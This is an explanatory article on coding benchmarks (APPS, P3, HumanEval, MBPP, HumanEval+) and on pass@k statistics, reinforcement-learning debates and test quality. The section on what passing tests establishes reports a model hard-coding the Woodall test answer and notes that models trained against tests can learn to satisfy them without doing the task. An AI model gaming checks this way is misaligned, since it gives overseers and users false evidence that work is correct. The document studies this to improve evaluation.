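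Schuster and colleagues also gave 30 of the puzzles to 21 employees of a large software company, with six minutes for each puzzle. The participants solved 24.6 on average, and only one solved all 30. The ten with less than three years of Python experience averaged 22.9 puzzles and 194 seconds per puzzle, while the other eleven averaged 26.2 puzzles and 149 seconds. Codex, with no English descriptions, needed about 1,000 tries per puzzle to match the less experienced group.

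Six minutes of a person's time is hard to compare with 1,000 samples from a model, so comparing which puzzles were difficult for each is perhaps more informative. Schuster and colleagues ranked the puzzles by how long people took and by how many tries Codex needed, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Codex tended to have trouble with the same puzzles as people did. This might be because it solved them in a similar way, but some puzzles are longer or more intricate and would be harder for almost any solver. The study was small, and the participants had volunteered through email and a hackathon, so they may have liked puzzles more than most programmers do.

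### HumanEval

HumanEval followed in July 2021. Chen and colleagues wrote its 164 problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, because Codex had trained on code from GitHub, which could include solutions to problems taken from the internet. For example, more than ten public collections on GitHub contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, one of the sources of APPS. Writing new problems made it less likely that Codex had seen the exact problems, but some of the tasks were still standard exercises, such as adding 1 to each number in a list.

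These are some of the first scores, for a single attempt at each problem:

| Model | Parameters | Code in its training | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 billion | no special training on code | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 8% of the data from GitHub | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of the data from GitHub | 11.4% |
| Codex | 0.3 billion | 159 GB of Python | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 159 GB of Python | 28.8% |
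| Codex-S | 12 billion | as Codex, plus standalone functions | 37.7% |

Training on code appeared to matter more than size. The smallest Codex model in the table did slightly better than GPT-J, another EleutherAI model, despite having a twentieth of the parameters. GPT-3 and the larger Codex make a better comparison, because they were the same size and differed mainly in Codex's extra training on code.

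Codex models that started from GPT-3 learned faster than models trained on code alone, but ended up no better. This surprised Chen and colleagues, who had expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help because the problems are stated in English. They suggested that there was so much training code that the head start no longer mattered. Python files also contain a lot of English in comments and docstrings, so a model trained only on code would have had many chances to connect descriptions with programs.

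GPT-3 may have understood some of the concepts in HumanEval even though it scored zero. Chen and colleagues had started the project because they noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from docstrings. A person who had never seen Python would also score zero, however well they understood what an even number was. The contrast with Codex shows that a model needs a lot of practice with code before HumanEval can measure its grasp of the concepts at all.

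Much of the code on GitHub consists of scripts, settings and data, which don't resemble HumanEval problems. To train Codex-S, shown in the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues therefore put together about 50,000 practice problems in the HumanEval format. They got 10,000 from contest and interview-preparation websites. For the other 40,000, they ran the tests of existing software projects and recorded each function's inputs and outputs. They discarded any problem that Codex failed in all 100 attempts, because they considered it either ambiguous or too hard.

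This extra training raised the score by nine points. Codex-S may have become better at working out what a function should do, but it had also trained on tasks very similar to the test. The gain probably comes from both, and the HumanEval score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Chen and colleagues also tested more directly whether Codex could combine ideas. They made up 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them in docstrings of increasing length. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. They pointed out that, unlike Codex, a human programmer who can handle a chain of two should be able to handle a chain of any length.

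The shape of this decline doesn't prove much by itself. If a programmer has a fixed chance of making a mistake at each step, the chance of a perfect program also shrinks by a constant factor with each added step. But a competent programmer's success rate wouldn't halve with each step, because that would mean getting half of these easy steps wrong.

### MBPP

The fourth benchmark was Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP, which Austin and colleagues at Google released in August 2021. They thought that language models had done badly on contest problems partly because the wording of those problems hides the method needed to solve them. MBPP problems are more literal, and a typical one is a single sentence, such as "Write a python function to find the sum of an array."

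Paid workers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote the 974 problems in MBPP. For each problem, they supplied a description, a working solution and three assertions to test it. They could look things up on the internet. The median solution is five lines long. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved lists, with some overlap.

A few problems depend on specialized knowledge. A solver who doesn't know that the nth hexagonal number is n(2n − 1) has to work out the rule from the assertions, so a failure may show only that the solver didn't know the definition. Other problems were unclear even to people, such as one that asked for "the number of squares in a rectangle" without explaining which squares to count.

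Austin and colleagues tested models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters. They hadn't specifically collected code files for training, and web pages containing code made up less than 1% of the training text. The prompt included a few solved problems. Each model wrote 80 programs for each of 500 test problems, and the largest model wrote at least one correct program for 59.6% of them. This qualifies the lesson from HumanEval, because a large general model could evidently learn to write simple programs even when code made up a fairly small proportion of its training text.

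The share of problems solved rose linearly with the logarithm of the model's size, so going from one billion to ten billion parameters added about as many percentage points as going from ten billion to 100 billion. Austin and colleagues saw no sign of this trend flattening at the largest sizes. Fine-tuning on 374 MBPP problems added about ten percentage points for most model sizes.

The 59.6% on MBPP can't be compared directly with Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval, because the MBPP figure counts a problem as solved if any of 80 programs passes, while the HumanEval figure is for a single try. Only about 17% of the individual programs that Google's largest model wrote for MBPP were correct, and Codex solved 70.2% of HumanEval when it had 100 tries at each problem. A fairer comparison would thus put Codex ahead both with one try and with many.

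Even that comparison wouldn't be very meaningful, because the problems and prompts were different too. MBPP's prompts include the same three assertions that are used to grade the program, whereas most of HumanEval's tests are hidden from the model. The choice of solved examples in the prompt also made a large difference. The best set that Austin and colleagues tried gave the score of about 60%, and many other sets did far worse. With no solved examples, the model solved 43.2% of the problems.

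The assertions seem to have been less help to the model than the examples were in the odd-elements problem. When Austin and colleagues showed the model only one assertion instead of three, it solved just three fewer problems. They concluded that the model was mostly not using the assertions to work out what the function should do. The result also makes it less likely that the model often passed by writing programs that fit only those three cases.

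The wording of the problems mattered more. Austin and colleagues corrected and clarified some of the problems by hand, leaving a set of 426 that they had checked. On 100 problems that they tested in both versions, the largest model solved 63 in the original form and 79 in the edited form, so over 40% of its apparent failures went away with the better questions. Of the 16 problems it solved only in the edited version, about 14 had actually changed.

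The remaining failures resembled Codex's failures on chained operations. In one problem, the model had to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a string. It counted the 0s and 1s correctly but never looked at the different substrings. Austin and colleagues found that problems with several requirements were often among the hardest, and that the model tended to solve only one part.

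### What the four tasks have in common and where they differ

| Benchmark | What the solver receives | What the solver writes | What decides a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | a long description in English | usually a complete program | 21.2 tests on average |
| P3 | a function that checks answers | an answer, or a program that produces it | the function itself |
| HumanEval | the first line of a function and a docstring | the rest of the function | 7.7 tests on average |
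| MBPP | a short description and three assertions | a complete function | the same three assertions |

Chen and colleagues report that the version of Codex that solved 28.8% of HumanEval on the first try solved only 4.1% of the introductory problems in APPS. Most APPS problems require a program that reads its own input and prints its output, a format unlike most of Codex's training data. The solver must also work out the task from a long description and then devise a method. A low score on APPS could reflect trouble with the format, the description or the method. HumanEval and MBPP scores are easier to interpret, but the problem descriptions often come close to spelling out the program, so a solver can write much of it by translating from English into Python.

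Schuster and colleagues deliberately left such translation tasks out of P3. A solver has to work out what a piece of code does and then find an input with the right effect, which seems closer to what we usually mean by reasoning about a program. But one correct answer is enough, so the solver doesn't have to find a general rule. In one puzzle about where two lines cross, a person wrote a formula that works for other lines as well. Two simpler search programs that Schuster and colleagues had built returned the numbers 2022 and 1, which were right only for that pair of lines. A HumanEval problem would normally rule out such answers because the function has to work on several inputs.

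Each of the four benchmarks leaves out something that another covers. P3 shows very little about whether a model understands English, and it leaves out problems that depend on common sense or facts about the world. APPS is the best of the four at testing whether a model can find a method, while HumanEval and MBPP are better suited to testing whether it can follow a simple instruction exactly.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

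Scores on HumanEval rose quickly. The best score reached 47% in 2022 and passed 90% in May 2024, according to CodeSOTA's *HumanEval*, a web page that collects published results. In *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues put the leading models at 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, and attribute most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems.

The figure for MBPP may be a little too high. Michels and colleagues estimated the most recent scores on both benchmarks because they had no single published number to cite. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports a best single-model score of 86.2% on MBPP, compared with 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. Some of the original MBPP problems may well be unsolvable except by luck, given how much scores improved when Austin and colleagues edited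 the questions in 2021, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that MBPP has become the harder test.

When the best models score this close to 100%, HumanEval is too small to rank them. Each problem is worth 0.6 points, so a model with 97% solved only about three more problems than a model with 95%. If the 164 problems are treated as a random sample of similar problems, the margin of error for a score of 95% is roughly three points.

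Many researchers now use HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but far more tests. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 95.2% on HumanEval+ and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2%, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. But on a set of simulated business tasks in the same paper, Opus 5 scored 66.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 32.1%.

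The wording of the prompt can also matter more than the choice of model. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested 27 prompts that varied in output format, assigned role and urgency. Depending on the prompt, the HumanEval+ scores of four GPT-4-era models each varied by 6 to 15 points. The range was smaller for the stronger models, so it may be smaller still for current ones, but even two or three points would be enough to change the order at the top of the table.

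HumanEval no longer separates leading models, and the clearest evidence is in *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026). Kadam tested several models on HumanEval+ and on problems from Codeforces contests held after July 1, 2026, when the models' training had already ended. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, a much weaker model from Google, scored 96.4% and 96.1% on HumanEval+, but 69.8% and 27.7% on the contest problems. Kadam regards HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the equivalent version of MBPP, as useful only for comparison with earlier work.

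APPS has largely dropped out of these comparisons. Michels and colleagues don't include it in their survey of coding benchmarks, and researchers who want contest problems now tend to use newer ones. Kadam's contest results are probably the nearest thing to a current score on the harder parts of APPS, although they use different problems. They suggest that the best models have gone from solving none of the competition problems in 2021 to solving most problems of a broadly similar kind, but still fail often enough for the scores to distinguish between models.

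P3 is harder to solve completely by design, because it includes a few major open problems. One is to find a new repeating cycle in the Collatz sequence, which would disprove the Collatz conjecture. If the conjecture is true, as most mathematicians believe, no such cycle exists and a full score is impossible.

Kadam's comparison doesn't show why Gemma did so well on HumanEval+. The contest problems were newer, so they couldn't have been in Gemma's training data, but they were also much harder. Gemma could have scored 96% on HumanEval+ and 28% on the contest problems whether it had learned to write short functions or memorized the 164 answers.

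## Scoring repeated attempts: the pass@k measure

The benchmark scores so far are based on between one and 1,000 attempts per problem. Researchers report these scores as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over the problems. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and about 70% with 100, and these figures support different claims about its ability.

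### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5, which Kulal and colleagues used in 2019, is to draw five programs for each problem and count the problems with at least one pass. The result is right on average but noisy, because it depends on only five draws per problem. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 programs per problem and calculated the probability that a random k of them would include at least one that passed.

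Suppose a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs out of n without picking any of them twice. Only n − c programs failed, so C(n − c, k) of these selections contain nothing but failures. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, suppose three of ten programs pass and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of those choices contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

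This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. If each program independently passes with probability p, then every selection of k programs has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. The expected share of all-failure selections is therefore also (1 − p)^k.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, uses the observed pass rate directly instead of counting combinations. In the example, it gives 0.832. This formula treats each program as if it were put back after being drawn, so the same failure can be drawn more than once, which lowers the estimate.

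The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, even though its value of 0.832 here is exactly right if p is 0.3. A model with p = 0.3 won't always produce three passes in ten. It might produce one or five, and because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens out, batches with too few passes lower the estimate by more than batches with too many raise it. Averaged over all possible batches of ten, the shortcut gives 0.760 instead of 0.832. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a team could improve its score just by drawing more programs. Chen and colleagues found that some of the shortfall remained even when n was more than five times k.

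Calculating the combinations directly is awkward, because C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Fortunately, most of the factors cancel:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × … × (1 − k/n)

This leaves one factor for each program that passed. In the example, the factors are 3/8, 4/9 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/12. If there are fewer than k failures, every selection of k programs includes a pass, so pass@k is 1.

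Pass@k has to be computed for each problem first and then averaged. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that applying the formula to the overall pass rate generally gives a different quantity. Codex, for example, had an overall pass rate of 28.8% on HumanEval. With that chance on every problem, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten tries. It solved 46.8%, because it passed some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

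### Temperature and the choice among samples

Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature suits one attempt and a high temperature suits 100. This follows from the way pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. Imagine three problems that each depend on a single token. The model gives the right token a probability of 80% in two of them and 20% in the third, where a wrong token is more probable. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it solves two of the three problems no matter how many attempts it gets. At temperature 1, it solves an average of 60% on the first attempt but nearly 100% within 100 attempts, because even the 20% token is almost certain to come up at least once.

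A low temperature therefore helps with a single attempt as long as the model's most likely choice is usually right. It also helps because a real program has many tokens, and a wrong choice at any of them could spoil it. With 100 attempts, such errors matter very little, and the main danger is writing the same wrong program repeatedly.

Someone who wants to use one of the 100 programs still has to find a correct one. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing with Codex-S, the version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one program and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose from 100. It solved 44.5% when they chose the program with the highest mean log-probability. This method averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token in the program, so it needs no tests.

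Choosing programs by the model's own probabilities therefore improved results only about a sixth as much as choosing them by the tests. Codex-S often wrote a correct program without rating it above the incorrect ones. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them sometimes did slightly worse than choosing at random, perhaps because a sum penalizes longer programs. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to write docstrings from code and chose the program that made the original docstring most likely. This did better than choosing at random but worse than using the mean log-probability.

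Problem descriptions in APPS include a few examples. Codex wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and Chen and colleagues kept only those that got three of these examples right. Choosing one of the remaining programs for each problem solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, compared with 4.1% without the filter. At least one of the 1,000 programs was correct for 25.0% of the problems, so the filter achieved most of the possible improvement. Using the examples to choose a program is fairer than using the hidden tests, because a human programmer would also try the examples.

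### What one success in a hundred shows

With a 0.17 chance per program, Codex would solve the odd-elements problem about 84% of the time within ten tries and almost always within 100. Its chance of writing a correct function to unscramble letters was only 0.005 per program, but it would solve that problem about 39% of the time within 100 tries. Codex doesn't understand which positions are even any better at k = 100 than at k = 1. About five in six of its programs for the odd-elements problem are still wrong, but pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of the k programs passes the tests.

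Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of k programs. Pass@100 doesn't measure whether a model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, because the oracle selects the program.

A model that finds a working function within 100 tries must already tend to write programs of roughly the right kind, because a random string of characters would practically never work. Failure at a large k is more informative than failure at k = 1, which may be bad luck. 1,000 wrong programs suggest that the model is more or less unable to find the solution, at least with that prompt.

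A stricter measure requires every attempt to pass. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of models acting as customer-service agents, introduced this measure under the name pass^k. Its estimator is the share of selections that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A model that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Codex has about a 61% chance of solving the odd-elements problem at least once in five tries, and about a one in 7,000 chance of solving it all five times.

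According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight, so it must have handled some tasks consistently. Newer models still show a gap. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage data-analysis tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times. *BC-Bench* (2026) uses the strict measure, which requires success on every attempt, for coding agents that can edit files and run programs before submitting an answer. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports both measures, treating pass@8 as a ceiling on what agents can do and pass^8 as a floor.

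For claims about understanding, pass^k seems closer than pass@k to what we expect of people. Someone who knows what an even position is should get the function right nearly every time. But consistency is easy to produce artificially. At temperature 0, all the programs are normally identical, so pass^k equals pass@k. A model that has memorized an answer will also be very consistent.

### Statistical objections

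In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using pass@k to rank models, mainly because it is unstable when k is close to n, the number of samples. If n equals k, the estimator can only return 1 or 0 for each problem, and one lucky program is enough to change the score from 0 to 1.

They propose estimating each model's underlying success rate with Bayesian statistics instead. For pass-or-fail problems with no prior information, the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so three passes in ten attempts give 0.333. The method also gives a range of plausible values for each model's overall score, and they advise against declaring a winner when two ranges overlap. In their tests of 11 models on the problems from one mathematics contest, the Bayesian ranking settled after about 44 trials per problem on average, while the pass@k rankings took about 70.

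The comparison is a little unfair to pass@k because Hariri and colleagues defined the correct ranking as the one their own method gives after 80 trials, which is the same as ranking by average accuracy. A model that is less accurate on average but solves a wider range of problems might deserve a higher rank on pass@8, yet their test would count that ranking as an error. Their results are a good reason not to use pass@8 as a substitute for accuracy, but they don't show that it is bad at measuring what it is meant to measure.

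Hariri and colleagues also objected that there was no exact formula for the uncertainty of a pass@k score. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* has since given one for the unbiased estimator. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculated worst-case margins of error and concluded that two to four times k samples are enough for a stable estimate. For all 974 MBPP problems, the worst-case margins were between 1.4 and 2 percentage points.

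*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against a cruder mistake, which is using the number of test cases as n in the formula instead of the number of independent programs. A single program that passed three of its ten tests would then get a pass@5 of 0.917, even though it is wrong.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

Since 2025, researchers have used pass@k at large values of k to argue about what reinforcement learning does to a model. During this training, the model writes several answers to each problem, software checks them (using unit tests for programming problems), and the training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. First-attempt scores usually rise, but it isn't obvious whether the model has learned to solve new problems or has become more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally.

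Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on difficult mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
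| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was much better with one attempt, but the original model solved more problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. In one stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the original model had also solved.

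They concluded that the training made models find correct answers more efficiently but did not give them new ways of reasoning. The original model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them. The trained model's answers were less varied, but raising its temperature to restore the variety didn't close the gap. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the score at every k. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve.

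The original models may have reached some right answers by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer to a given problem at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 problems they checked from a school-level set, the original model had reached the right answer by sound reasoning at least once.

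In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked far more answers by having another language model judge the reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters outscored the original on two years of AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. It had no advantage on another set that included many physics problems. The judge was a fairly small model that sometimes made mistakes, and Wen and colleagues tested only mathematics.

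Programming should provide clearer evidence, since a random guess won't pass a set of unit tests, but the results conflict. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a trained model beat its starting model on LiveCodeBench by about ten percentage points at every k from 1 to 1,024. On two versions of the benchmark, the trained model solved 30 and 23 problems that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that training raised the score at k = 128 by 5 points on LiveCodeBench but only 1.2 on AIME, and attributed the smaller gain to AIME's limited range of possible answers.

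Yue and colleagues' larger programming model and the larger model in *AceReason-Nemotron* started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, so their results probably differ because of how each was trained. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports that the tests in the other model's training set accepted some incorrect programs, and that training on unfiltered problems from such sources caused a sudden drop in performance. The disagreement may therefore partly reflect the quality of the training rather than the limits of reinforcement learning.

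*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a new ability. The researchers adapted an old computer game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a programming notation for it that no model could have seen. A model with four billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training failed because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore began by giving credit for each test passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

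A model that fails 128 times could still have a tiny chance of success, so a pass@128 of 0% doesn't prove that the ability was absent. But the rise from 0% to 100% is hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent. Models trained this way did well on harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, but poorly on problems that required a different kind of solution.

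*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the falling scores at large k. The paper's model made eight attempts at each training problem. A problem that it solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so more practice on it can't raise that score. But more practice can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the average first-attempt score on two test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

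The total fell because more problems became unsolvable during training than became solvable, but some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts did become solvable. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above its original level on the harder test sets. This rise is better evidence of a gain than the individual problems that became solvable, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts almost half the time. Their experiments covered only mathematics and models of about seven billion parameters.

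The statistical objections to pass@k also apply here. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve, and the estimator is noisiest when k equals n. AIME also has so few problems that each one counts for more than three percentage points. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on many benchmarks, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

Two other papers suggest that both sides may be partly right. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that the range of problems a model can solve first shrinks and may then grow if training continues long enough. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability where a model already succeeds, but may produce new behavior near the limit of its ability. This fits the evidence fairly well, although that evidence comes from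 models much smaller than the leading ones.

The dispute also depends on treating a rare success as an ability. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its tries before training and 90% afterwards. Its pass@1000 is practically 100% both times, so that measure shows almost no improvement. A teacher would probably say that a student who improved that much had learned to solve the problem.

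## What passing the tests does and does not establish

Before a pass can show that a model understood a task, the program has to be correct, and a few tests can't guarantee that. One MBPP problem requires a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. These are its three tests:

| String | Character | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| hello | l | heo |
| abcda | a | bcd |
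| PHP | P | H |

One problem asks for a program that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. In all three of its tests, the character occurs exactly twice, so deleting every occurrence also gives the right answer. Austin and colleagues found that all the programs their best model wrote for this problem deleted every occurrence, and all of them passed. These programs fail on a harder test, where removing the first and last "l" from "hellolloll" should give "helollol" but they return "heoo".

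To estimate how common such cases were, Austin and colleagues wrote deliberately awkward tests for 50 MBPP problems. The model had solved 33 of them (66%) according to the original tests, but only 29 (58%) once the new tests were added. About 12% of its apparent solutions were therefore wrong, although with such a small sample the true share could be from about 3% to 28%. A problem still counted as solved if just one program passed the harder tests, so the share of wrong programs among those that originally passed may have been higher.

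Another problem requires a function that recognizes Woodall numbers, which have the form n × 2ⁿ − 1. The sequence begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. The three tests, which the model could see in its prompt, expect True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. One of the model's programs amounted to this:

```python
def is_woodall(n):
    return n == 383
```

The programs that deleted every occurrence were at least attempts at something like the task, but this one contains nothing about Woodall numbers. Austin and colleagues found it "somewhat alarming", though they saw such answers only rarely and noted that the model must have had some notion of how tests relate to programs. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that models trained against tests can learn to satisfy them without doing the task. A program could also pass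 these three tests without copying an expected answer, for example by returning True for every odd number.

Tests check only a sample of a program's behavior. If a program is wrong on 1% of possible inputs and the test inputs are chosen at random, it will pass eight tests about 92% of the time and 764 tests about 0.05% of the time. Good test writers do better than random selection because they look for awkward cases. But if they think only of strings in which the character occurs twice, a hundred more tests of that kind won't reveal errors on other strings.

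### How many passes are false

A false positive is a wrong program that passes every test. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for these among the APPS problems that had only two or three tests, by checking every program from GPT-Neo that had passed:

| Tests per problem | Problems | Passes | False passes | False passes per unsolved problem | False passes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 890 | 12 | 8 | 0.9% | 67% |
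| 3 | 765 | 6 | 1 | 0.1% | 17% |

They reported the figures in the fifth column and concluded that there was less noise than in most naturally annotated datasets. That is a fair conclusion about the overall score, which changes by a fraction of a percentage point. But readers who want to judge whether a particular pass is correct need the last column, which shows that most passes on problems with two tests were false.

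Both percentages can be right because GPT-Neo actually solved only four of the 890 problems. Before any tests, the odds that a program was wrong were therefore 886 to 4, or about 222 to 1. A wrong program passed 0.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that a correct one would always pass. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing program was wrong are 222 × 0.009, or about 2 to 1, which matches the 8 false passes and 4 real ones.

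Suppose a much better model correctly solves half of the same 890 problems, and its wrong programs also pass 0.9% of the time. It would have about 4 false passes and 445 real ones, so fewer than 1% of its passes would be false. The true share is probably higher, because a better model's wrong programs are likely to be nearly correct, which makes them harder to catch. If 20% of them passed, about 17% of the model's passes would be false. In either case, the same tests can be quite good for confirming a strong model's successes even if they are nearly useless for confirming a weak model's.

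Problems with yes-or-no answers are especially easy to pass by luck. A program that guesses at random has a one in four chance of passing two such tests, but a negligible chance if the answers are large numbers. The model must first infer that the only possible outputs are "YES" and "NO", which Hendrycks and colleagues found current models could do without difficulty. Random guessing stops working with more tests, since the chance of passing 21 is about one in two million. However, a program that always prints "NO" passes any number of tests if the expected answer is always "NO".

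*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which presents a system for solving contest problems, reports much higher rates than the 12% for MBPP. For each benchmark, the researchers took 50 problems that a model with about one billion parameters had apparently solved, and read one passing program for each:

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
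| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

CodeContests is the researchers' own collection. They added tests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number by one or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and those whose tests all had the same expected output, so that a program could not pass by always printing "NO".

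The rates in this table are shares of passes, like the last column in the APPS table, and they depend on how many programs the model wrote. The researchers drew 200 programs per problem for HumanEval, 10,000 for APPS and a million for CodeContests. If each wrong program has a one in 10,000 chance of passing, a model that can't solve the problem still has a 63% chance of at least one pass in 10,000 attempts. Weak tests therefore inflate pass@k at very large k more than they inflate pass@1, at least on problems the model can't really solve.

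Programs that are correct but too slow are a less serious problem for claims about understanding, because a model that writes one has understood the question and found a method that works. In contests, however, the hard part is often finding a fast method, so a model that writes a slow program may have understood the question but missed the insight the question was designed to test.

### Generating better tests

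HumanEval had the same weakness. For example, one of ChatGPT's incorrect programs passed the original tests. The function has to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted them, but then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that doesn't keep its elements in order. The values in the original tests happened to come out in order anyway, but if both lists are 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6.

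*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that looks for such inputs automatically. It first prompts ChatGPT with a problem's reference solution and some existing inputs to generate new ones meant to test difficult cases, producing about 30 inputs per problem. EvalPlus then changes these at random according to their type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1 from it, removes or repeats part of a string, and inserts, replaces, repeats or removes items in a list. It also changes the list items themselves by the same rules.

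Some of the resulting inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote preconditions for 83 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and EvalPlus discards inputs that violate them. It then runs the model's program and the reference solution on each remaining input and compares the outputs. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem, up from 9.6 by their count.

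Almost all the scores fell. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. Across the 26 models that Liu and colleagues tested, the largest falls were 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. These are percentages of the original score, so a fall of 19.3% takes a model from 50% to about 40%. The falls did not grow with k for every model. ChatGPT lost 10% of its score at pass@1 (69.4% to 62.5%) but only 3% at pass@100 (94.0% to 91.1%), presumably because a fairly strong model that writes a wrong program that passes the old tests will usually also write a correct one in 100 attempts.

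Some rankings also changed. WizardCoder and Phind, two open models based on Code Llama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval with one program per problem, but both beat it on HumanEval+.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues built a smaller version of HumanEval+ with about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its score with all 764. They compared three ways of choosing the tests. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on tests that ran every branch of the reference solution, so most of its mistakes went unnoticed. It scored 82.9% on tests that caught small bugs deliberately added to the reference solution. Tests that had caught other models' wrong programs worked best, lowering its score to 78.7%, which suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes.

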